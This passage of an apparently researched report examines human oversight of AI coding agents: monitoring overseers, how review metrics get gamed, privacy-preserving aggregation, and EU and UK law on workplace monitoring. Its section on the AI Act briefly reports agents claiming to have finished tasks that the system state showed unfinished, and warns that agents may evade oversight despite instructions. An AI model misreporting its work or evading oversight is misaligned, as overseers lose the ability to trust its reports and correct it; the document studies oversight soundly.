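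A check for destructive actions would not have stopped the agent, because it ran no dangerous commands. A developer who approved each step would probably have missed the problem too, because every step was harmless. Finding the problem required someone who knew how scientists are supposed to do this analysis and had the time and records to check it.

A well-chosen cue can reveal some errors quickly but miss others. In another case, a researcher checked an agent's analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate. If they didn't, something had already gone wrong. Checking the plot takes seconds, while reading the messages agents exchange can take much longer. Passi and Singh describe another system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about presidents' birthplaces. But the plot can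 look normal even when the agent has shifted every label by one video frame, which is an easy mistake to make because some programming languages count from zero and others from one.

Passi and Singh want the companies that build agents to let users click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. They also want clearer controls for setting limits before the agent starts. Organisations that use agents should obtain access to the relevant logs before adopting a product, decide in advance what counts as an incident, and specify who can halt a run, revoke the agent's access or demand a restart. Those people need time for this work as part of their job.

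These recommendations rest on fieldwork and argument, and Passi and Singh don't test whether they reduce errors. Passi also co-wrote the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so the agreement between the two works is not independent support. Still, the recommendations address failures that can't be fixed with breaks and prompts. If the shop's developer notices that foreign addresses are missing but has no authority to delay the migration, being more alert won't save the old table.

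## Surveillance costs, gaming and ways to limit them

A log of every permission prompt a developer answered, and how many seconds each answer took, helps an employer judge whether oversight is working, but it also shows how the developer spent the day. Employers monitored staff electronically long before AI agents existed, so researchers know a fair amount about how monitoring affects people, though mostly from jobs very different from overseeing an agent.

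### What monitoring does to people at work

Electronic performance monitoring means using technology to observe, record and analyse how people do their jobs. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, estimate its effects. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples with 17,512 people in total, and *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples. The next table gives the correlation between monitoring and each outcome, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The first column uses figures from a preliminary version of its meta-analysis.

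| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing | – | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

Monitored people are somewhat more stressed. If an employer monitored half its staff and the correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.11, about 54% of the monitored staff would be above the median for stress, compared with 46% of the others. If the correlation was 0.19, the figures would be about 58% and 42%.

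Neither analysis found a reliable improvement in overall performance, which is the usual reason for monitoring people. Ravid and colleagues found a small gain in task performance (0.11), but Siegel and colleagues found none in the quantity or quality of work. The two analyses probably share many studies, so their agreement about stress is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between monitoring and stress in workplaces but none in laboratories, where monitoring may last only minutes. In one experiment, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Workplace studies are more realistic, but most can't rule out that employers monitor the more stressful jobs.

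### Purpose, transparency, feedback and control

Ravid and colleagues sorted studies by what staff had been told the monitoring was for. In the next table, an asterisk marks correlations whose confidence interval excludes zero.

| Stated purpose | Attitudes to work | Performance | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisal, loss prevention or profit | −0.20* | 0.05 | 0.15* |
| Safety or administration | 0.05* | 0.16* | 0.16 |
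| Training and development | 0.20 | – | – |
| None | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.19* |

People seem to view monitoring for safety more favourably than monitoring for appraisal, but three of the four figures for attitudes rest on only three samples each, and Siegel and colleagues found no clear difference between purposes. Stress was about the same for each purpose where it was measured, but no study of monitoring for development measured it. Telling developers that the data is for safety may make them more receptive to monitoring, but probably won't make them feel relaxed about it.

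Ravid and colleagues also found that people have more positive attitudes when monitoring is more transparent and less invasive. They rank monitoring of thoughts, feelings and physiology as the most invasive, followed by the body and its location, and then task performance. A heart sensor is a poor choice because it ranks as more invasive than a review record and did not distinguish caught defects from missed ones in the silent-defect experiment.

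In the analysis by Siegel and colleagues, monitoring that gave people feedback was associated with much lower job satisfaction (−0.31, compared with −0.10 without feedback) and more stress (0.27, compared with −0.02). Performance targets were also associated with lower satisfaction. The feedback results are discouraging for anyone designing a supportive scheme, but the researchers tested each feature separately, and feedback at work often comes with a target or from a manager who has also seen the data. The results may therefore be weak evidence about feedback that only the overseer sees.

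People may also mind having no control over what an employer collects. *A study on the positive and negative effects of different supervisor monitoring* argues that electronic monitoring lowers remote employees' self-efficacy (their belief that they can do the job) because they have no say in how their performance is assessed, and that this reduces their effort. However, in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance*, Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025) found the opposite among 223 employees in China. Developmental and preventive monitoring were both associated with better performance, partly through higher self-efficacy. The study collected data at two points in time, which is better than one, but it can't establish cause as an experiment could.

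*The impact of perceived algorithmic management on employees' physical and mental health*, published in September 2026, links management by algorithm to worse health, partly through frustrated autonomy and partly through fear of being replaced by AI. Developers whose every correction of an agent is logged could reasonably worry that the log will help train their replacement.

The finding on stress probably carries over best to overseers of agents, because it holds across several purposes and kinds of monitoring. The performance findings carry over least, because many of the pooled studies measured things like typing speed or ratings of call-centre staff, and half the studies in the analysis by Siegel and colleagues date from 2009 or earlier. An overseer performs well by noticing rare errors, and monitoring could make people work harder without making them better at spotting them.

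### When oversight data becomes a personnel record

Review times are easy to reuse because two managers can interpret them in opposite ways. A manager responsible for safety may conclude from three seconds per prompt that a developer isn't reading, while a manager responsible for the release date may conclude from twenty seconds that the developer is slow. If both can see the log, the developer has to guess which of them will decide the next promotion. Cigna's monthly scorecards counted the cases each doctor had cleared, so they rewarded only speed.

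Once people expect the data to affect their pay or their job, they have a reason to hide what the employer most needs to know. Suppose the online shop's developer approves deleting the old table, and an hour later starts to wonder about the foreign addresses. Last night's backup still contains them, so speaking up now would save them. But if a bad approval lowers the developer's score, saying nothing may seem safer.

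Overseers who fear being scored can also reject requests just to look vigilant. A developer can turn down a few harmless requests a day, since the agent will just try again. These regular rejections make the developer's record look like a careful overseer's.

Nobody seems to have tested this with overseers of agents, so the argument relies on evidence from other jobs. The small rise in counterproductive behaviour is consistent with it, as is the finding that monitoring for appraisal is associated with worse attitudes. Ethical Systems' research summary *Workplace Surveillance* reports that monitoring harms job satisfaction more when employers use it for punishment. But none of this research measures whether people conceal mistakes, and the correlations are modest.

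Pressure to reuse the data may also come from outside the organisation. Hunter and colleagues suggest that insurers could offer lower premiums to organisations that run drills with planted errors, and that smaller organisations could hire specialists to run and report on them. An insurer needs to know how well the organisation catches errors, which it can learn without seeing anyone's name.

### What 15 out of 20 says about one person

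Individual scores are also too imprecise for most of the decisions a manager might want to base on them. Suppose an overseer catches 15 of 20 planted errors, a catch rate of 75%. A standard way to calculate the range of plausible long-run rates is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of planted errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.75 and n = 20, this gives

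(0.846 ± 0.213) / 1.192, or about 53% to 89%

So in the long run the overseer may miss anywhere from one in nine such errors to nearly half of them. A colleague who caught 12 of 20 would have an interval of 39% to 78%, and one who caught 18 of 20 would have an interval of 70% to 97%. Both overlap widely with the first overseer's interval.

Ranking overseers makes the problem worse because it draws attention to the extremes. If ten overseers all had a true catch rate of 75%, chance alone would typically give the best of them about 18 catches out of 20 (90%) and the worst about 12 (60%). The manager might well promote one and retrain the other, although they were equally good. If the rule were to retrain anyone who scored below 70%, each of the ten would have a 21% chance of being retrained.

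More planted errors would narrow the interval, but the airport data showed that a dependable score takes months to collect. An employer with 20 results per person can use them to discuss with the whole team which errors got through.

### How people game the measures

A measure of oversight is useful when it usually accompanies what the employer wants. Reading a script takes time, so a long review is some evidence that the reviewer read it. Goodhart's law applies once the employer rewards review time itself, because reviewers can let the time pass without reading. Drivers did much the same when they learned how small a movement would silence the steering-wheel alert.

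Suppose the online shop requires developers to spend at least 15 seconds on any request that changes data. A developer who used to approve in three seconds now opens the prompt, checks their messages and then approves. The average review time has risen fivefold, but developers are reading no more than before. This may be visible in the log, since review times will cluster just above 15 seconds for both short commands and long scripts.

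A rejection quota does more damage. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, two of them bad, and the employer expects overseers to reject at least 5%. An overseer who spots both bad requests must also reject eight sound ones to meet the quota. A careless overseer can meet it by rejecting ten at random, which gives each bad request only a 5% chance of being caught. Both overseers have the same rejection rate, and both make the agent waste time reworking sound requests.

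Publishing the rate of planted errors encourages developers to guess which requests contain them. If developers know that exactly three requests in every hundred are planted, and the software reveals each one after they answer, they can keep count. A developer who has seen only two after 97 requests knows that one of the last three is planted, and can catch it by rejecting all three unread. A developer who has already seen three can stop paying attention until the next hundred begins.

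The employer can prevent the counting by giving each request the same small, independent chance of being planted. Overseers can then know the average rate without being able to predict when the next planted request will come. This lets the employer announce the scheme and keep only the timing and content secret, though Ethical Systems also associates continuous or unpredictable monitoring with worse effects.

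### Signals that are hard to fake

A signal is hard to fake if producing it takes about as much work as overseeing the agent properly. By that standard, most signals in a review record are easy to fake.

| Signal | Cheapest way to produce it without reviewing |
|---|---|
| Long review time | Wait |
| Files opened | Open each file and close it again |
| Questions to the agent | Ask "are you sure?" every time |
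| Rejections | Reject something harmless |
| Gaze on the code | Stare at the screen |
| Self-rated thoroughness | Choose a higher number |
| A written reason for each decision | Have another AI system write it |
| A relevant check of the database | Run the check and ignore the result |
| Catching planted errors without rejecting sound requests | Find out in advance which ones are planted |

The last signal is the hardest to fake because guessing doesn't help. An overseer who rejects 30% of requests at random will catch about 30% of the planted errors but also reject about 30% of the sound requests, so their sensitivity (d') is zero. The only way to get a high catch rate with few false alarms is to tell faulty requests from sound ones, which is what the employer wants.

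This protection fails if people share the answers. Colleagues may warn each other about this week's fake deletion, so the employer needs new errors, and different ones for different people. An overseer might also pass requests to a second AI system and copy its verdicts. Whether that counts as cheating depends on whether the overseer does the same with real requests. If so, oversight may have improved, though the employer should know that software is now checking the requests.

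A relevant check is the next best signal. The shop's developer has to know that the number of foreign addresses matters before thinking to count them in both tables, and the log records the result. But people can see the right evidence and miss what it means, as some participants in the silent-defect experiment did.

Easily faked signals remain useful as long as nobody gains from faking them. An employer can use review times to find out which prompts people skim, provided that no bonus or penalty depends on those times. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers reward high-quality oversight and remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Removing the targets is the safer place to start because it requires no data about individuals, whereas rewarding good oversight requires a score that people then have a reason to game.

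### A scheme that collects less

Most of these costs depend on who holds the data and what they can do with it. At the online shop, a more limited scheme could work like this:

1. The review record stays on the developer's own machine. Software there calculates review times, overrides and the results of planted errors.
2. The developer sees the results first and chooses when to look at them.
3. Once a quarter, the machine sends four numbers to someone outside the developer's line of management. These are the planted errors shown and caught, and the known sound requests shown and rejected. That person adds up the team's numbers and deletes the individual ones.
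4. The machine deletes its detailed records after 30 days and keeps only the running counts until the next quarterly report.
5. A written rule bars managers and the personnel department from using any of this for appraisal, pay or dismissal, and neither has access to it.

Keeping the record on the developer's machine stops a manager from browsing it only if the employer, who usually administers the machine, can't copy the file and read it. The software would have to encrypt the record with a key that the developer holds. Developers could then tamper with their own results, but they would have little reason to when nothing depends on the results, which is one advantage of having the fifth step as well as the first.

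Private feedback is meant to help people correct themselves without others watching. The findings on feedback and stress are a reason to test whether it does. The shop could let developers turn the feedback off and, after a month, ask those who kept it on whether they found it useful.

At the rate used in the earlier example, thirty days of detailed records would contain about 30 planted errors per person. That is too few to score anyone dependably, so short retention makes employers somewhat less tempted to try. But damage may come to light months later, after the detailed records have been deleted. Employers can keep the agent's action log for longer, since investigators mostly need to know what the agent did and what the prompt showed. The law may also require longer retention of some records.

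Employers will be most tempted to use oversight data in personnel decisions after an accident or during layoffs, when a ranked list of overseers would be convenient. They should write down in advance any exceptions to the rule that keeps this data out of personnel files. One reasonable exception would let investigators see how the overseer handled the request that caused the accident, but not the overseer's past catch rates. A drawback of keeping the data separate is that a manager won't know a developer is struggling unless the developer tells someone.

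When someone misses a planted error, the software on their machine can warn them, but anything stricter, such as a training course, would have to be voluntary. Hunter and colleagues treat widespread failure as a possible fault in the system, which might call for more safeguards or, in extreme cases, removing the AI. Team-level results are enough to detect widespread failure.

### Giving overseers a say

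Overseers often know which measures would encourage the wrong behaviour. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three experts checked an AI system's grading of student tests and then designed interfaces for the job. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they used the AI's known weaknesses to look for wrongly awarded points, or concentrated on borderline cases.

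An employer who measured the share of answers opened would have rewarded the approach that these experts thought worked worst. The employer could have learned this with very little effort by talking to the experts first.

The participants wanted to understand their responsibilities clearly, see how the AI reached its decisions, contribute meaningfully to the work, and have contact with other overseers. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with a model of good work that includes autonomy and tolerable demands. They argue that a badly designed oversight job weakens overseers' motivation, and therefore the fitting intentions that effective oversight requires. A monitoring scheme imposed from above could also weaken both.

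The workshops were small, covered only one grading task, and did not test whether the resulting designs catch more errors or how people react to monitoring. They are better evidence that overseers have useful suggestions than that any particular design works. An employer setting up monitoring could ask overseers to help decide what the software records, how long it keeps the records, who sees the results, and how to challenge them.

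### How Anthropic studies users in aggregate

Anthropic already studies how people oversee agents without showing its researchers individual conversations. It uses a tool that first appeared in *Clio* (2024) and that it renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains how the tool works. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed set of questions about each, such as what task the user is working on. Software groups similar answers, and Claude writes a short description of each group. The system drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, and researchers see only the descriptions and counts.

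Analysis of this kind can still produce useful findings about oversight, such as that experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. Anthropic used this finding to draw a conclusion about rules and products, not about individual users. It advises against requiring people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and suggests asking whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

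Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch in aggregated results because nobody can read the conversations. Claude also tends to find whatever a question presupposes. If an employer asked how the overseer fell short in each session, Claude would list failings even for a flawless team, so the question needs to allow "nothing notable" as an answer.

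Monitoring can also overstate human involvement. When Anthropic checked Claude's judgements by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved in an action, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The finding that 73% of agents' tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop is therefore an upper limit. An employer who used a model to judge whether overseers were engaged could similarly overestimate their engagement.

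The privacy protections have passed one outside test. Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London the group descriptions it planned to publish, $1,000 in Claude credits and two weeks to identify users. They identified no one but linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially in future studies.

An ordinary employer would find it much harder to provide the same protection. Anthropic's test assumes an outsider who has only public information, but a manager knows details such as who was working on a given day and who has never used a particular database. The employer's data would also come from far fewer people. Anthropic based another study on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each, whereas a team of 20 overseers would supply hundreds of sessions each.

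In small groups, people can work out a missing number by elimination. In Anthropic's example, 70% of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the remaining one must show high frustration. If the shop reported that 12 of its 20 overseers caught most planted errors and seven caught about half, everyone would know that one person had done worse, and some could probably guess who.

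Aggregation also limits only what researchers see, since the raw conversations remain on Anthropic's servers. An employer who copied this design would still have a complete record of each overseer and need the retention limits and the barrier.

### Adding noise to a team's result

Even a single figure for the whole team can expose one member. Suppose 20 overseers each face 10 planted errors, and the employer reports that they caught 150 of the 200. If 19 of them add up their scores and get 146, they can work out that the last one caught only four.

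Differential privacy prevents this by adding a random number to the result before anyone sees it. This limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any published result, and the parameter ε (epsilon) sets the limit. With ε = 1, changing one person's whole record can make any published result at most e, or about 2.7, times as likely. A manager who thought it equally likely that someone had caught all ten errors or none could be at most 73% sure of either after reading the report, even if they knew everyone else's results.

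The amount of noise depends on how much one person could change the result. Someone who went from catching none to catching all ten would change the team's catch rate by 10/200, or 5 percentage points. The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero:

scale = 5 / ε = 5 percentage points

standard deviation = √2 × 5 ≈ 7.1 percentage points

An observed catch rate of 75% would therefore be reported as between 60% and 90% in 95% of reports. The noise is more than twice as large as the chance variation in 200 results, which has a standard deviation of about 3 points. If the true rate fell from 80% to 60% between two reports, the drop would be only about 1.8 times the standard deviation of the difference, so the employer might well miss it or put it down to chance.

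The next table gives the standard deviation of the noise, in percentage points, for other choices. A smaller ε means more privacy.

| Overseers | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 500 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Planting more errors doesn't reduce the noise. With 50 per person, one of the 20 overseers could change 50 of the 1,000 results, which is still 5 percentage points. Only more people or weaker privacy would help. The employer could protect each single answer instead of each person's whole record, which would cut the noise for 20 overseers to about 0.7 points. But that would hide only whether someone caught a particular error, not their pattern over all ten, which is what a manager cares about.

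Repeated reports also weaken the privacy protection. Twelve monthly reports with ε = 1 can add up to ε = 12 over the year, which guarantees very little privacy. To keep the yearly total at 1, each report would need an ε of 1/12, and the noise for 20 overseers would then have a standard deviation of 85 percentage points. A single yearly report would keep the standard deviation at 7.1 points, but it could then take up to a year to learn that a team has stopped reading prompts.

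Differential privacy suits a company with hundreds of overseers but is a poor choice for a single small team that needs quick answers. A small team could pool its results with other teams, or report the exact team figure and rely on the written rule and the person who adds up the numbers. Overseers should have a say in that choice because they bear the risk if the rule fails.

### Measuring the interface instead of the person

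An employer can avoid much of this trade-off by testing the prompts instead of the individual overseers. Suppose the shop wants to know whether showing row counts next to a deletion request helps overseers catch errors. For each planted error, the software picks one of two layouts at random and stores only the layout and whether the overseer caught the error. If overseers catch 60 of 100 errors with the old layout and 80 of 100 with the new one, the improvement is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 32.

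Comparing the catch rates of two prompt layouts requires no names, because careful and careless overseers see both layouts about equally often. Overseers also have little reason to game the result, since a low catch rate counts against the prompt, not the overseer. The same approach works for other interface properties, such as how many prompts a task produces, how many repeat an earlier one, and how many show what a command will do to the files.

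Anthropic attributes approval fatigue to the number of approvals that Claude Code requires by default, and the remedies Anthropic describes change the product. One is a sandbox that isolates the agent's tools so they can't do dangerous things, although someone has to configure it for each new capability.

Measuring the interface won't identify the one overseer who approves everything unread. For most work, blocking a command or keeping a backup is a better safeguard against that person than keeping records on all 20 overseers. If someone can delete a production database alone, the employer may reasonably want to know more about them. An announced test in a training environment, with enough planted errors to give a dependable score, would provide this information without a permanent record of the person's working day, though people may check more carefully in a test than at work.

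## Legal duties and limits

EU law has few rules on how well the online shop's developer must oversee an agent, but many on how the shop may check that oversight. The most specific duties come from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, but its rules on human oversight cover only systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts CVs or scores people for credit. A coding agent that moves addresses between two tables isn't among them, so these rules probably don't apply to it. They would apply to an agent that ranked job applicants, even if it ran on the same model.

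### When the AI Act's rules apply

The first high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The table combines dates from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work | 2 February 2025 |
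| Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, in weaker form since July 2026 |
| Enforcement powers of national authorities | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and managing workers | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The new dates are fixed, but a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if someone later changes its design significantly.

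The duty to support staff's understanding of AI isn't limited to high-risk systems, so it does apply to the shop. Since the amendment, the shop has to take suitable measures, such as training, but doesn't have to guarantee that the developer reaches any particular level of understanding.

### Duties to enable oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider, the organisation that develops a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this includes enabling overseers to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent this bias, so an overseer who knows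 about it can still approve the wrong deletion.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the system operates. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises the Act for placing only minimal obligations on deployers to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. Neither article explicitly requires anyone to check whether the overseers catch errors.

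Sterz and colleagues compared a nearly final version of the Act with their four conditions for effective oversight. They found that it covered causal power and epistemic access but had little equivalent to fitting intentions. An employer that trained an overseer and provided a working stop button would therefore probably comply with both articles, even if it also paid the overseer a bonus for speed.

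The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a record of overseers in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera with a database. At least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The system's log must identify these people and record when each use of the system started and ended, which database it searched and the input data that led to a match. But the log doesn't have to record how carefully they compared the faces, so it could be complete even if both people confirmed the match without comparing them.

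Technical standards could lead to stricter expectations. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, that would set out how to meet the Act's requirements on logging, transparency and oversight. Once the EU publishes such a standard in its Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply, according to Data Protection Report. If the final version called for measuring catch rates, many providers would start doing so.

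### How the duties fit AI agents

Article 14 assumes that people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and can halt or reverse what it does. *Regulating AI Agents* calls this assumption naive for agents. When a deletion takes a fraction of a second, a recent backup gives the shop's developer more control than a stop button does.

Overseers must also be able to interpret the system's output correctly, which is difficult if the output is false. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites agents that reported finishing tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. It also warns that agents may evade oversight even when their instructions forbid it, because their training text contains many examples of people and organisations doing so. This gives a reason to expect evasion but doesn't show how often it happens. Article 12 helps a little by requiring high-risk systems to be able to record events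 automatically, which would give overseers a record to compare with the agent's account.

A logged approval proves only that someone had the chance to object. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) is more optimistic, treating a person's logged approval or rejection of a proposed action as the oversight that the Act envisages, provided that the software is good at choosing which actions to escalate. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, and a log of those approvals would have looked like evidence of compliance.

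### Guidance and a more general duty

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) goes further than the AI Act. Under its definition, oversight is effective only if human involvement has a tangible positive effect, such as preventing harm. The paper recommends auditing, sampling and giving overseers enough time for each review. It also warns organisations against treating overseers as scapegoats when a system fails. It offers no legal interpretation, so its guidance is not binding.

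Singapore's government launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The voluntary framework asks organisations to decide which agent actions need a person's approval and to take account of automation bias.

UK data protection law gives people extra safeguards when an organisation makes a significant decision about them without meaningful human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, has advised organisations to track how often reviewers accept or reject an AI system's output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree and can't show that they really assessed the output, their decisions may be treated as fully automated under the law. Employers therefore have a reason to keep a record of reviews, though a high approval rate alone can't establish whether the reviews were meaningful. The guidance concerns decisions about individuals, so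 it wouldn't cover the deletion of a database table.

The shop may nevertheless have a duty to test its oversight under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Customers' addresses are personal data, and the shop must protect them from accidental loss. Article 32 calls for regular testing of how well security measures work, where appropriate. If the developer's approval is what protects the address table from the agent, the wording arguably makes it one of those measures, though this is not settled law. Such a duty wouldn't require scores for individuals, because the shop could test the team's catch rate or check that its backups work.

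### What data protection law allows

Under the GDPR, an overseer's review times, gaze recordings and planted-error results are personal data if someone can link them to that person, so the employer needs a legal basis for collecting them. Consent is usually a poor basis at work, because employees may not feel free to refuse. Employers often rely on their legitimate interests instead, which requires them to show that the monitoring is necessary and that workers' rights don't outweigh its purpose.

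Even then, the employer must tell staff about the monitoring, collect only the data it needs and delete that data when it no longer needs it. It can't freely reuse data from a safety scheme to decide who gets promoted. Heart measurements may count as health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

Before starting monitoring that is likely to put people at high risk, the employer must carry out a data protection impact assessment. The assessment describes the planned monitoring, examines whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures to reduce them. Guidelines from EU data protection authorities treat systematic monitoring, scoring and a power imbalance between employer and employee as signs that an assessment is necessary, and a scheme that scores individual overseers has all three. Where appropriate, the employer must also seek the views of the people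 affected, which gives overseers a legal argument for having a say in the design.

The AI Act leaves these rules in place and lets member states protect workers further. In Germany, for example, works councils have a right of co-determination over technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance.

### The Amazon logistics case

French authorities have considered whether an employer may flag suspiciously fast work. In December 2023, the French data protection regulator, CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million over its monitoring of warehouse staff. According to CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), workers used handheld scanners to record tasks such as shelving items, and Amazon turned each scan into indicators of quality, productivity and inactivity. Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which ruled in December 2025.

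| Practice | CNIL, 2023 | Conseil d'État, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "Stow Machine Gun": flags an item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one | Unlawful | Lawful |
| "Idle time": flags a scanner inactive for ten minutes or more | Unlawful | Lawful |
| "Latency": flags shorter interruptions | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Keeping all the indicators for 31 days | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Fine | €32 million | €15 million |

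CNIL accepted that Amazon needed to manage its warehouses precisely, but found the three indicators went too far. They allowed monitoring to the nearest second, and workers could have to justify every short pause. Amazon also had plenty of other information. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, the scanners fed 43 quality indicators, and supervisors could see a worker's latest error and the time of each scan. CNIL considered weekly totals per employee enough for appraisal and training.

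Amazon argued that it measured idle time to investigate problems in the supply chain, not to control workers' every movement. It nevertheless said it would stop using the speed signal and raise the idle threshold to 30 minutes, SecurityWeek reported.

The Conseil d'État disagreed with CNIL, holding that the indicators didn't exceed what Amazon's legitimate interests required or intrude excessively on workers' privacy and working conditions, according to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026). According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*, the court reasoned that the speed indicator flagged possible mistakes so that someone could correct them, didn't require anyone to work at a particular pace, and applied to only one of the four main tasks. The court also understood the latency indicator as covering only the time just before and after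 scheduled breaks. This description is narrower than CNIL's, which may help to explain the different result.

But Amazon couldn't show why purposes such as coaching and performance evaluation required it to keep every indicator for 31 days. The court called this serious negligence. The remaining fine also reflected failures Amazon hadn't contested, such as poorly secured video surveillance.

### Applying the judgment to review times

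Suppose the online shop flags any approval that takes less than two seconds when the request would change customer data. This closely resembles the Stow Machine Gun, because a very short interval suggests a possible mistake and the flag gives someone the chance to correct it. On the court's reasoning, the shop could probably rely on its legitimate interests if the flag leads to a second look at the request and doesn't become a speed target. Limiting the flag to risky requests would help. The shop might have a stronger case than Amazon, because it is protecting its customers' data as well as its own business.

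The shop would need a reason for how long it keeps each measure. The limited scheme described earlier deletes detailed records after 30 days, one day sooner than Amazon did. That doesn't make the scheme unlawful, since Amazon's failure was to keep everything for the same period without justifying it, and the shop's records would stay on the developer's own machine. But a personal baseline calculated from the last 300 prompts needs only six working days of data if the developer answers 50 a day, so deleting review times after two weeks would be easier to defend than keeping them for 30 days. The results of planted errors have to cover a longer period, but the shop can keep them as running counts.

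There are important differences between scanning parcels and reviewing an agent's actions:

- Speed is weaker evidence of a mistake in software. Two seconds can be enough for a one-line command, and looking time was a weak guide to which of the students using Clover would accept bad lines. An employer will struggle to argue that monitoring is necessary if the signal barely predicts missed errors. A fixed limit works better where no review is possible in the time, as with Cigna's reported 1.2 seconds per claim.
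- Pauses can be a good sign. In the silent-defect experiment, participants who fixed the defect spent more of their time not typing. An idle-time alarm could make developers justify the very thinking that the employer wants from them.
- The court considered fixed thresholds for unusual events. A model that compares every answer with the person's own history is closer to the constant, detailed measurement that CNIL objected to.

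The judgment also doesn't bind courts in other EU countries. The Conseil d'État declined to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose interpretation would have applied throughout the EU.

### Inferring fatigue and emotions

The AI Act bans using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Breaking the ban can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's definition of emotion recognition depends on biometric data, which covers behavioural as well as physical characteristics. Inferring frustration from the way someone types might therefore count as emotion recognition, while logging which files a developer opened probably wouldn't.

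The Act's ban on inferring workers' emotions probably doesn't cover a camera that detects drowsiness in an overseer. The recitals say that emotions don't include physical states such as pain or fatigue, and give the example of detecting tired pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. Tools that detect approval fatigue are a less certain case, because a person can be wide awake and still approve requests out of habit. A tool that infers only whether someone read a request is more likely to fall outside the ban than one that labels people bored or stressed.

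The safety exception is narrow under the Commission's guidelines, so employers can't rely on it to cover general stress monitoring. A system that qualifies must still comply with the GDPR, and the Act also lists emotion recognition among its high-risk uses. A watch's heart and breathing measures couldn't reliably identify missed defects, so an employer would take on a lot of legal work for little benefit.

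### When the monitor is itself high-risk

Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that Annex III also includes AI systems for employee monitoring and performance evaluation. Software that monitors the shop's overseers could therefore face stricter rules than the coding agent they oversee. Whether it does depends on four steps.

1. The software must be an AI system, which the Act defines as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A script that divides approvals by prompts probably doesn't qualify. A neural network that looks for patterns of overreliance does. A simple regression of review time on request length is harder to classify.
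2. Its intended purpose must be to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour. A tool that estimates each developer's attention fits that description. A tool that compares two prompt layouts without recording names doesn't.
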